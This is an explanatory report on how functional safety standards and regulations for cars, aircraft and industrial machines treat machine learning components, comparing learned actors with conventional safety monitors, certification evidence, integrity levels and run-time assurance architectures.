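# How safety regulation pushes machine learning into or out of oversight roles

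## Actors, monitors and the certification of safety software

Before a company may sell a machine that can injure people, such as an aircraft, a car, an infusion pump or an industrial robot, it usually has to show that the machine's software is safe enough. The laws and engineering standards for showing this were developed for programs in which an engineer had written every step, whereas a machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Regulators and standards bodies are still working out what to require of such models, and much of what they require depends on the model's job. A model that steers a car faces different requirements from one that only warns the driver. The rules therefore give designers a reason to use machine learning for some jobs and not others, which may or may not make people safer.

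Consider a car that has to brake for a pedestrian. Engineers could build it in at least four ways.

Engineers could let a neural network drive a car. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which engineers tune on examples until its outputs are mostly right. This one uses camera images to set the steering and speed. A few lines of ordinary code run alongside it, reading the distance to the nearest obstacle from a laser sensor and comparing it with the distance the car needs to stop. That stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. A car at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) that can slow by 7 metres per second every second needs 14 metres. If the gap shrinks to nearly that, the code applies the brakes.

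The engineers could also swap the jobs. Ordinary code would hold the lane and the speed by formula, and a network trained to recognise pedestrians would brake if someone stepped out and the code had not slowed the car. In a simpler car, a human might do all the driving while the network only sounds an alarm. Alternatively, the network could drive while a human watches the road, ready to brake.

The same pedestrian detector could be used in all four cars, but the consequences of missing a pedestrian would differ. If the network is driving under the laser check, the check may still stop the car. If the network is the check, the car depends on how the driving code handles obstacles. A driver who relies on the alarm may see the pedestrian anyway. A driver who is supervising the car has to notice that it isn't slowing down, and may have about a second to do so.

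### Four roles

The actor is the component or person that chooses and carries out the action. A monitor watches the actor or the surroundings and can warn, block or take over. An adviser gives information or a recommendation to a person, who then decides. The fallback is the simpler option that has to take charge when a monitor intervenes: a basic controller, a safe state such as standing still, or a person. Switching off the power is a good fallback for many factory machines but would be dangerous for an aircraft in flight.

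A monitor that can only warn differs little from an adviser. A collision alarm, for example, monitors the road but leaves the decision to the driver. This report classes it as an adviser because it cannot prevent a collision unless the driver acts on the warning.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), treats simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors because it makes them reliable. It gives the example of a mobile robot in a factory that must not hit anyone. A monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects, as in the car example above. This check works less well on a public road, where a car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down a little for a moving vehicle, because a plain laser signal does not distinguish the two. A car that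 stops for everything is too cautious to be of much use. The designer of a conventional monitor may therefore have to choose between a check that is easy to trust and one that has enough information, and the second option tends to bring machine learning back into the monitor.

A component's role also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Automatic emergency braking is the standard example. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a 2024 rule from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, defines it as a system that warns the driver of a coming collision, brakes if the driver does not respond, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. These definitions are useful whatever happens to the rule. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that litigation and a government freeze have left carmakers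 unsure when it will take effect and in what form. Under this definition, emergency braking monitors and advises the driver, but it is an actor with respect to the brakes because it chooses to brake and does so. It may also have its own monitor, such as a check that cancels the braking when the radar shows an empty road.

A safety function's role can change again when an automated system replaces the human driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive). It classes emergency braking as a momentary intervention that does not change the driver's role. From Level 3 up, the automated system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, including avoiding crashes, so a function that once monitored the actor becomes part of it.

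SAE assigns roles according to how a system is designed, regardless of how people behave when using it. A driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control switched on still has the role of driver. That is reasonable for a taxonomy, but it means that a design can give a human the role of monitor even when nobody is actually monitoring.

### Learned components and the word "deterministic"

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, while a conventional component does what engineers specified and coded. Real products mix the two. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, points out that the lower software layers of a neural network are often ordinary C++ libraries, which engineers can review as they would any other code. The trained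 parameters on top of those libraries are the difficult part to review.

People in this debate often call conventional software "deterministic" and imply that neural networks are not. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a paper on what AI governance might learn from aviation, defines a deterministic system as one that gives the same output for the same input, and claims that a network trained on data does not meet this definition. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI, contrasts "deterministic code" with the statistical inference of neural networks.

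Most of the models that end up in cars and aircraft are deterministic in the strict sense set out by Pai (2025) in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a NASA Ames paper on learned components in aircraft. In this sense, a trained model that has stopped learning, or is "frozen", is a fixed function that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The Bureau of Indian Standards report also describes many AI systems as deterministic once trained. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* identifies an exception. Some models, including most chatbots, pick their output partly at random, so they can answer the same question in two ways even when frozen. A pedestrian detector normally has no such random step.

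The frozen model lacks a complete written specification. For the laser check, an engineer can write "brake when the gap is less than v²/2a plus a margin", and a tester can check the code against that sentence. Nobody can write an equivalent sentence for what a pedestrian half hidden behind a van in the rain looks like in pixels. Engineers instead use training data and a formula that scores the model's mistakes during training, but these contain no individual statements that a tester could trace to individual pieces of behaviour. CoDANN II, an earlier aviation study quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes this better than the usual formulation does: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." This correctly describes how engineers arrive at the model, but it does not mean that the model behaves randomly.

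If learned components are hard to verify because they lack a specification, they should be easier to verify where one exists, and this seems to be so. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) deals with ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Lookup tables already hold the right answer for each situation the system covers, so engineers can check a network against them exhaustively, but no such table exists for street scenes.

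Determinism also shapes how the model fails. Its errors are systematic: an image that fools it once will fool it every time. Yet one can still speak of a failure probability, because chance enters through the inputs. Pai defines it as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model gets the input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(x) is how often x turns up in use. Suppose the images that a detector gets wrong make up one in 10,000 of those the camera delivers. Its failure probability is then 10⁻⁴ per image. Move the car to a snowier country and the figure changes, although the model has not. And a second copy of the same model, fed the same images, gives no protection at all, because it is wrong in the same places.

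Bugs in conventional code are systematic errors too, but engineers can look for them by comparing the code with its written specification.

### What certification asks for

The procedures vary by sector but follow the same basic steps. The maker starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the product could hurt someone and how badly. The severity of the harm, and in some sectors its likelihood, determines an integrity level, a grade of required rigour. Industrial equipment has safety integrity levels (SIL), cars have automotive ones (ASIL) and aircraft have development assurance levels (DAL). The maker then produces evidence in proportion to the level. Finally, somebody decides whether the evidence is sufficient. For some products the maker may decide alone and sign a declaration, for others an independent body has to agree, and for an airliner a public authority decides. European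 law calls the procedure conformity assessment.

Approval can cover more than the product. UN News (2026) reports that new UN regulations on automated driving require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems over the vehicle's whole life. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments are credible and that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and they must keep monitoring and reporting its performance on the road.

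A software integrity level reflects how disciplined the development process was, not a measured failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* cites an aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a function as critical as flight control, but Pai explains that engineers have only ever divided up and verified such numbers for hardware. The software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and set out a disciplined development process instead. Pai expects regulators to ask for both a disciplined process and a failure probability from learned components, which would be a heavier demand than conventional software faces.

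Some of the rules depend on whether a component performs a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards report takes its definition from IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, which describes a safety function as one meant to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. Emergency braking qualifies because its purpose is to prevent collisions. Steering does not, because its purpose is to get the car to its destination, even though a steering failure can kill people. A rule based on purpose will therefore treat braking and steering differently, though one based on the consequences of failure may not.

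Standards writers distinguish between these roles in their work on AI. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is the planned successor to the technical report. According to the scope published by the British standards body BSI, it covers AI inside a safety-related function and, as a separate case, a safety-related function that uses "conventional technology" to guard an AI system. Its volume of worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

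### Safety credit

The amount of evidence required for a component depends heavily on its safety credit, which is the risk reduction that a safety case attributes to it. A component without credit may prevent many accidents, but the argument that the product is safe does not depend on it. The Bureau of Indian Standards report classifies AI of this kind as Usage Level C, which includes techniques that clearly reduce risk further and whose failure would not raise the risk above the acceptable level.

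Pai works through an example in which a camera on a taxiing aircraft feeds a neural network that detects "No Entry" signs, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. Although entering the wrong taxiway or a road is serious, the safety assessment rates the loss of the alert as MINOR, because the pilots are supposed to be looking for the signs themselves. They are the primary barrier, and the alert is an extra layer in case they are distracted. The alert may therefore be lost once in a thousand flight hours, a million times the rate allowed for flight control. The system can also apply the brakes on its own, but Pai leaves that function out of the assessment and notes that doing so affects the result.

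The timing shows how much the design depends on the pilot. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to work from at most 85 metres away. The design allows the pilot three seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or a little over a second, for the network to detect the sign and the software to confirm it across a run of 12 images. The light rating is sound as long as pilots keep looking for signs, but if they come to rely on the alert, the aircraft depends on the network more than the safety case accounts for.

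A company with a good sign detector therefore has an obvious incentive to present it as an aid to the pilot and to be cautious about letting it control the brakes. Such incentives might not actually move machine learning from one role to another. A designer may use a network for perception because nothing else works, or keep a human in charge because of liability or nervous customers, and would have done the same under any rules.

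Whether people end up safer depends largely on how good the monitors are. The central quantity is the miss probability, the chance that a monitor fails to stop a dangerous error once it has occurred. If an actor makes a dangerous error every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in a hundred of them, an error gets through every 100,000 hours. But this calculation is valid only if the one-in-a-hundred rate holds for the errors this actor actually makes. A learned monitor trained on the same images as a learned actor may well miss the same pedestrians.

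Monitors can also do harm by intervening when nothing is wrong (a false intervention). In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards report, the monitor is a human driver. An automated car is driving unusually slowly because there is black ice on the road, and the driver, unaware of the ice, takes over.

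## Why software standards fit conventional code better than trained models

Software does not wear out, so when a program fails, the cause is usually a mistake somebody made while specifying or writing it. Safety standards therefore concentrate on how people do that work. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, write that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, is based on the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable.

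Software standards work only if the methods they prescribe find mistakes. Most of these methods either compare the program with a description of what it should do or rely on a person who can understand its code. There is no complete description of what a neural network should do, and nobody can work out what it does by reading its weights.

### From requirement to code

For example, under DO-178C, the guideline that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, a team writes high-level requirements, refines them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then writes the code. It has to trace every requirement to the code and all the code back to a requirement. This is easy for the laser check, because one requirement gives the formula for the stopping distance, another sets the margin, and each has its own line or two of code. The team must justify or remove any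 line that no requirement explains.

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, works in much the same way. Developers refine safety requirements into an architecture and then into individual units, and test the result at each level.

A pedestrian detector can have a clear top-level requirement, such as "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". The difficulty in tracing that requirement to the next level is that somebody has to define a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki try to write such a definition. A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is very probably a pedestrian, but so is a person in a wheelchair. Anything eight feet tall or more is very probably not a pedestrian, but neither are most things below eight feet. A definition that mentions heads and arms would still require somebody to define a head in pixels.

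Developers can specify the training images instead, for example how many should show snow or darkness, and check the collection against those requirements. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, recommend this but do not think the training set can replace a specification. A specification applies to every possible input, including those missing from the training set. Training does not count as verification either, because it is the process that fits the model to the training images.

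Both standards also expect people to review the design and the code. A reviewer of the laser check can notice that somebody forgot to square the speed, but a reviewer of a neural network sees a long list of numbers, none of which looks wrong. Some learned models are easier to read. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, and each node can stand for something familiar, such as temperature. Salay and Czarnecki think that a reviewer could find bad logic in a readable pedestrian detector without a specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like. But more powerful models are typically harder to read.

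### Full coverage of a small pedestrian detector

Developers must also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests exercised. DO-178C sets the target by integrity level. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. ISO 26262 uses the same three measures and highly recommends the last one only at ASIL D, its top level.

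The tests come from the requirements. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains something nobody asked for. Coverage is therefore one of the main ways to show that a program has no unintended function.

Now consider a very small detector. It takes a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, passes it through 100 hidden units and adds up the results:

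```
score = starting value
for each of the 100 hidden units:
    total = bias of this unit
    for each of the 4,096 pixels:
        total = total + weight × pixel
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
    score = score + output weight × total
if score > 0:
    report "pedestrian"
else:
    report "no pedestrian"
```

The program is about a dozen lines long, but it reads 409,801 numbers that came from training.

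Two test images, out of roughly 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible ones, are normally enough for the detector to meet the coverage criterion for Level A, the most critical aircraft software. The detector has to report a pedestrian in one image and not in the other. Both images run through the loops. Some hidden units will normally total less than zero and others more, so the first "if" comes out both ways. The second "if", which decides whether to report a pedestrian, comes out differently for the two images. Every statement has then run and every decision has gone both ways. Each decision contains only one condition, so this is enough to meet the Level A criterion.

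Replacing the 409,801 numbers with ones from a network that detects letterboxes would leave the code unchanged, and two suitable images would again give full coverage. Similarly, if the training images included no wheelchair users, the detector might miss every wheelchair user, but no line of code would be missing and coverage would still be complete.

Two tests would also give full coverage of the laser check, and they would not prove it correct either. But the laser check, unlike the detector, has a formula from which the tester knows what it should do at any speed and distance. The tester can therefore choose further tests around the point where the check should start to brake.

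One could treat a network's hidden units as branches and test each one both on and off, but this takes only a few images and so proves little. Testing every combination of 100 units could take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, or about 10³⁰. Researchers have proposed measures in between. However, hidden units are not there to meet particular requirements, as branches in ordinary code should be.

Unintended function is also hard to find in a trained model. If most pedestrians in the training images were on zebra crossings, the network may have partly learned to detect zebra crossings. No separate block of code does this, so there is nothing for a coverage tool to flag or an engineer to delete.

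DO-178C has no clause against neural networks, but a network cannot meet several of the standard's objectives in the usual way, so the European aviation regulator EASA is developing a separate process for learned components. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) overstates the restriction when it lists DO-178C among the standards that ban AI at high integrity levels.

### Two analyses of ISO 26262

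In 2017, Salay and colleagues assessed whether each of the 75 software techniques in Part 6, 34 of which apply to individual units, would work on a learned component. About 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply, including the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which has no counterpart in a trained model. Others carried over unchanged. Testers can try boundary values on a component without knowing what is inside it, and they can inject faults into a network by breaking links or changing weights at random. But the highly recommended techniques that carried over belonged mostly to the lower integrity levels, so developers had the least guidance for components whose failure would do the most harm.

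The 2018 analysis looked separately at the two causes, the missing specification and the unreadable model. For each integrity level a, Salay and Czarnecki calculated the share of methods that would survive:

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_{m} C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_{m} R(m,a)}$$

Here C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 otherwise, and R(m,a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The averages over the four ASILs were as follows.

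| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable model | 26% | 97% |

A neural pedestrian detector has both problems, and the analysis gives no figure for that combination. Since a method has to work despite both, at most 26% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods can still apply. The exact percentages don't matter much, because they depend on the researchers' judgement of what "works" and a count of methods doesn't measure safety, but the loss of methods is large even if the figures are somewhat off.

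The researchers proposed a rule for the start of development that would require engineers to write a conventional program for a safety requirement whenever they can write an acceptable one. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" would go to conventional code working with laser or radar, and "detect pedestrians within 10 metres" to a learned component. The obstacle detector is often enough because every pedestrian is an obstacle, but it is not enough when the car can no longer avoid a collision and has to select what to hit. The rule would keep machine learning out of simple monitors like the laser check and leave it the perception tasks that nobody can fully specify. For those tasks, the researchers would use whatever partial specification exists, such as the limit on a pedestrian's height, to check the model's output while the car is driving.

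Borg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), after a literature review and workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. They found that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks. Their recommendations included a "safety cage", a monitor around the network.

These analyses are out of date in one respect. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that carmakers can now also use ISO 21448, which covers harm from a system that has not malfunctioned but isn't good enough at its task, and ISO/PAS 8800, which adds safety requirements for the AI system to the ISO 26262 development cycle. These additional documents were written because of the mismatch in Part 6 of ISO 26262, and test coverage of a network's code is still no more informative than it was in 2017.

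### The "not recommended" entry in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, mentions artificial intelligence in Part 3 of its 2010 edition, where tables grade software techniques for each SIL. Row 5 of Table A.2, on software architecture, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2, 3 and 4. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

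The entry is limited to AI for "fault correction", though people often shorten it to "IEC 61508 does not recommend AI above SIL 1", and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* presents it that way. The accompanying explanation in Part 7 is rather favourable, stating that AI can support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervisory actions very efficiently, since "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications". That sounds like an expert system, a program built from explicit if-then rules, rather than a neural network.

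*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) connects the entry with the standard's objection to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. On this reading, the standard's writers worried that a control system would respond unpredictably to its own faults. The entry would therefore not apply to AI that is part of the control function from the start, since that AI would not be a response to a fault.

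If this reading is right, the entry hardly supports the way people now use it. It discourages a network that watches a controller for faults and corrects them, which is a kind of monitor, but it does not cover a network that steers a car or recognises pedestrians. The narrow reading is the better one, but it gives designers limited help, because a pedestrian detector that falls outside row 5 still has to satisfy the rest of Part 3, including traceability and review.

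"Not recommended" is also weaker than "forbidden". Under IEC 61508, a designer who wants to use such a technique has to explain why during safety planning, with reference to the properties in Annex C, and get the assessor's agreement. For this entry, those properties include correctness against the specification, understandability, predictable behaviour and a design that people can verify and test. A neural network is weak on most of these, so its use is hard to justify. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* finds the standards for railway software, process plants and machinery, which follow IEC 61508, just as rigid about AI.

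A designer might offer the assessor measured performance instead. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, gives a pessimistic assessment of this approach. SIL 4, which the Copenhagen Metro needs for functions such as speed control, tolerates fewer than 10⁻⁸ hazards per hour, whereas AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy. The two figures measure different things. A detector that processes ten images a second and gets 99% of them right makes 360 mistakes an hour, but most of them will do no harm if it gets the next image right. To compare the figures, one would have to know how often mistakes last long enough to cause an accident.

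Testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate SIL 4. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* puts the requirement at 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single train. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and the earlier hours might no longer count after a significant change to the model.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers another option, writing new tables that list measures for a particular kind of AI at each SIL. At any given SIL, the new measures should be as effective as the old ones are for programmed software. The paper expresses doubt that anyone can support a claim of equal effectiveness in practice.

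### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a more detailed approach, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies AI by what a designer uses it for and by how well existing safety methods fit it. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged. The document is guidance and contains no requirements, but Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done.

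There are six usage levels. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from TR 5469.

| Usage level | Where the designer uses AI | Possible example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers emergency braking, with safety credit |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, where it cannot make decisions automatically | A network that looks for early signs of wear in the brakes |
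| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that generates part of the braking code |
| B2 | Only during development, for a function that cannot make decisions automatically | A tool that helps to write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network that brakes early, without safety credit |
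| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect on it | A voice assistant for the radio |

The technology class in TR 5469 depends on the available methods. Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify additional methods that close the gap. For Class III, no known methods close it. One product can contain technology from several classes. The libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model itself is likely to be Class II or III, and TR 5469 does not specify which.

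Combining the two gives the following result.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing risk-reduction concepts plus additional requirements, chosen for each level | No suitable set of methods known at publication |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C the model may learn only during development. At level D it may go on learning in use.

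Level C matters most for monitors, because it allows a maker to add protection without claiming safety credit for it. Suppose that a conventional laser check stops 99 of every 100 dangerous approaches, and that this alone makes the risk acceptable. The maker then adds a learned pedestrian detector that brakes earlier and handles nine out of ten dangerous approaches before the laser check has to act. This cuts the demands on the laser check to a tenth, and TR 5469 gives a changed demand rate as its example of level C. There may be far fewer accidents, but the maker cannot count the improvement in the safety case. If the maker wants credit for it, the detector moves to level A1 and needs the evidence required for a safety function.

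A maker who believes in a learned monitor but cannot prove its reliability can still install it as an extra. This is sensible as long as the monitor does no harm of its own. A detector that brakes hard on an empty motorway creates a new danger, even if the maker claims no safety credit for it. The maker therefore has to show that the risk from false interventions is acceptable, as well as the risk from missed pedestrians.

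A learned actor can also fall under level C. If a network drives the car and the laser check is the safety function, the network's mistakes change how often the check has to act, which fits that level. Under this classification, the burden therefore rises when the safety case relies on the learned component, whether that component acts or monitors.

Level C offers limited help because the combined table's "no suitable set of methods known" entry appears to cover it too. Even a monitor without credit would have no recognised route if its technology were Class III. Much then depends on whether the maker and the assessor regard a particular network as Class II.

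In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, Steimers and Bömer, of the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, criticised this part of a draft. Experts were writing the document because existing standards did not deal with AI, they objected, yet the class depended entirely on how well a technology complied with those standards and not on its particular features. They also objected that the usage levels ignored how dangerous the whole system was. Both points are fair if the classes are read as a measure of risk. The classes work better as a description of the available methods, so that the same network could move from Class III to Class II when somebody publishes a good way to verify it. Assessing the danger still requires the hazard analysis and the SIL.

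Ladkin has a different complaint, that TR 5469 does not deal adequately with adaptive control. TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model that holds the knowledge and an algorithm that uses it to produce, for example, a prediction. It treats the algorithm rather like an ordinary software library, which existing methods can handle. Ladkin compares this description with the NF-15B, a modified fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s with a neural network in its flight controls. The network was meant to let the pilot fly normally even after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. In Ladkin's diagram of such an aircraft, the model represents the state of the aircraft and its surroundings, and the controller that uses the model is itself a neural network. A wrong command from this controller could cause a crash, so it is very different from an ordinary library.

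Ladkin is right about controllers that keep learning in flight, and the limit on learning at levels A1 to C supports his point. His argument is less convincing for a frozen controller, because one can treat the trained weights as the model and the code that runs them as the algorithm, and because a prediction is only one example of an output, as he acknowledges. He also objects that the document does not define "model" or "algorithm". The published text does define "AI model", but not "algorithm".

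### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

IEC is now adding the classes to IEC 61508 itself. Voting on the final draft of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification on artificial intelligence among the changes to Part 1, and IEC has added definitions of three "software technology classes" to Part 4. IEC's list of changes to Part 3 does not mention the old entry on fault correction, so it is unclear whether that entry remains.

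Under an earlier draft of Part 1, whose scope BSI published for comment, the standard would apply to Class I software without additional requirements. Class II software would also have to meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. The standard would not apply to Class III software even with those requirements, although designers could still use SILs for the hardware that runs it.

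For Class II, the new edition of IEC 61508 therefore depends on a second document, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. The requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that guard an AI system, and AI used as a tool to develop or verify safety functions. Part 2 contains guidance, and Part 3 contains the worked examples. If the new IEC 61508 comes out before Part 1, the maker of a Class II pedestrian detector will have a standard that allows the detector in principle, but will still have to agree with an assessor on what evidence to provide.

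## Splitting a function between a learned actor and a certified monitor

A carmaker that cannot verify a neural network may still be able to let it drive, largely unverified, if a simpler monitor checks each action before the car carries it out. If an action is dangerous, the monitor hands control to a fallback. The engineers then need strong evidence that the monitor and the fallback work, but much less evidence for the network. The car that uses a laser to check a learned driver's actions follows this pattern.

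### Simplex

The Simplex architecture is an early version of this split. Its decision module switches between a high-performance controller that has not been proved safe and a simple one that has. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the term to a 1998 paper on control systems by Seto and others. Lui Sha, who called the idea "using simplicity to control complexity", described an aerospace version in 2001.

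The decision module has to act before anything has gone wrong. A car travelling at 14 metres per second, ten metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but it needs 14 metres to stop and no fallback can save it. The module therefore has to check whether the fallback could still keep the car safe after the actor's next action. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can do this. In state x, the module accepts an action u only if

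$$F(x,u) \subseteq R$$

where F(x,u) is the set of states that could follow. The safe envelope is R, or some smaller region inside it that is easier to compute.

Suppose the module decides ten times a second, and the network might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the next decision. In that tenth of a second the car covers 1.4 metres and reaches 14.3 metres per second, and it then needs 14.6 metres to stop. The module has to brake when the gap falls to about 16 metres, rather than 14. Each extra tenth of a second's delay in the sensor or the brakes adds roughly another 1.4 metres.

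If the check is right, the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle, whatever the network chooses. Simplex is attractive for machine learning because this guarantee depends on assumptions about the car and the road but none about the network. On a wet surface where the car can slow by only 4 metres per second squared, for example, the stopping distance is 24.5 metres, so the 16-metre threshold is too short.

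*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), a paper on cyber-physical systems (computers that control machinery), drops the requirement that engineers prove the fallback safe in advance. The fallback proposes a sequence of commands, such as braking to a halt in the lane, and the decision module predicts where the sequence would lead. If the sequence would end safely, the module stores it and lets the actor continue. If a later check fails, the car follows the last stored sequence. Even a neural network could then serve as the fallback, but the module must compute much more while the car is moving, and engineers have to trust its predictions.

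### Doer and checker

In automated driving, the monitor often checks a planned path instead of a single command. Engineers call this design doer/checker or commander/monitor. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe a typical one in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. The commander uses its sensors to find free space on the road and plans a trajectory. The monitor finds the free space separately, with software that should be simpler and safer. A small checking component then tests whether the trajectory lies entirely inside the monitor's free space. If it does, the component passes the trajectory to the steering and brakes. Otherwise, it blocks the trajectory and a backup system takes over.

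The checker is the most critical component. Mehmed and colleagues assume that engineers can build it to ASIL D and that it fails silently, sending nothing when it breaks down.

The checker tests whether a trajectory is safe, which is easier than testing whether it is correct. When the researchers modelled the design formally, their software found a case they describe as not so obvious. A faulty commander plans the wrong trajectory, but the checker accepts it because it happens to lie in free space. The car doesn't hit anything, though it might miss its exit.

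### Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269

Aviation has a published standard for the same idea, ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (current edition 2021). It offers "run-time assurance", meaning checks during flight, as an alternative to proving at the design stage that every component is sound. The actor is a "complex function", which can be any function that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance, including a neural network or a part bought from a car supplier. The maker has to provide sufficient evidence for all four components that surround it.

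| Component | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Validates data and checks them for consistency | A way to turn untrusted data into data the other components can use |
| Safety monitor | Watches the aircraft, the complex function or both | A threshold that leaves enough time for recovery |
| Switch | Passes on commands from one source | An unambiguous selection from the monitor |
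| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | The ability to do so wherever the complex function operates |

The monitor acts at a threshold inside a second limit that the aircraft must never cross, much as the 16-metre threshold exceeds the 14 metres the car needs to stop. Control may return to the complex function after a recovery, but designers must prevent rapid switching back and forth.

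Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. Designers have to fill any gap in this coverage or keep the aircraft out of it. For example, if a drone's only recovery function is a parachute that needs 50 metres of height, the learned pilot may not fly below 50 metres, even if the monitor works perfectly there.

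One example for the standard is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over, and the human pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls. ISO/IEC TR 5469, by contrast, would allow learning in use only for AI that has no effect on a safety function. In another example, from the German Aerospace Center, a monitor ends a cargo drone's flight if the drone crosses a geographical boundary, to keep it from flying over a populated area.

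ASTM also lists a commercial benefit for makers, who can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This suits machine learning because developers often retrain their models.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that a learned component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture ensures they do not affect the system's safety. This places heavy demands on the monitor, which the integrity rules reflect.

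### Integrity levels for the actor and the monitor

In cars, ASIL decomposition is the rule that lets an actor with weak evidence into a critical system. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to separate parts, each of which may get a lower level. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) lists the permitted splits in Part 9. An ASIL D requirement can become C and A, B and B, or D and QM. QM stands for quality management, the ordinary development process of a competent company, with no safety integrity level. If A counts as one, B as two, C as three, D as four and QM as zero, each split adds up to the original level. ISO has since replaced the 2011 edition (ISO, 2018) and is working on another revision.

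The two parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. If either condition fails, both parts keep the original level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) also explains. Two copies of the same software are generally not independent enough. A component that selects between the two parts must generally keep the original level too, because a stuck switch would disable the protection however good the monitor was.

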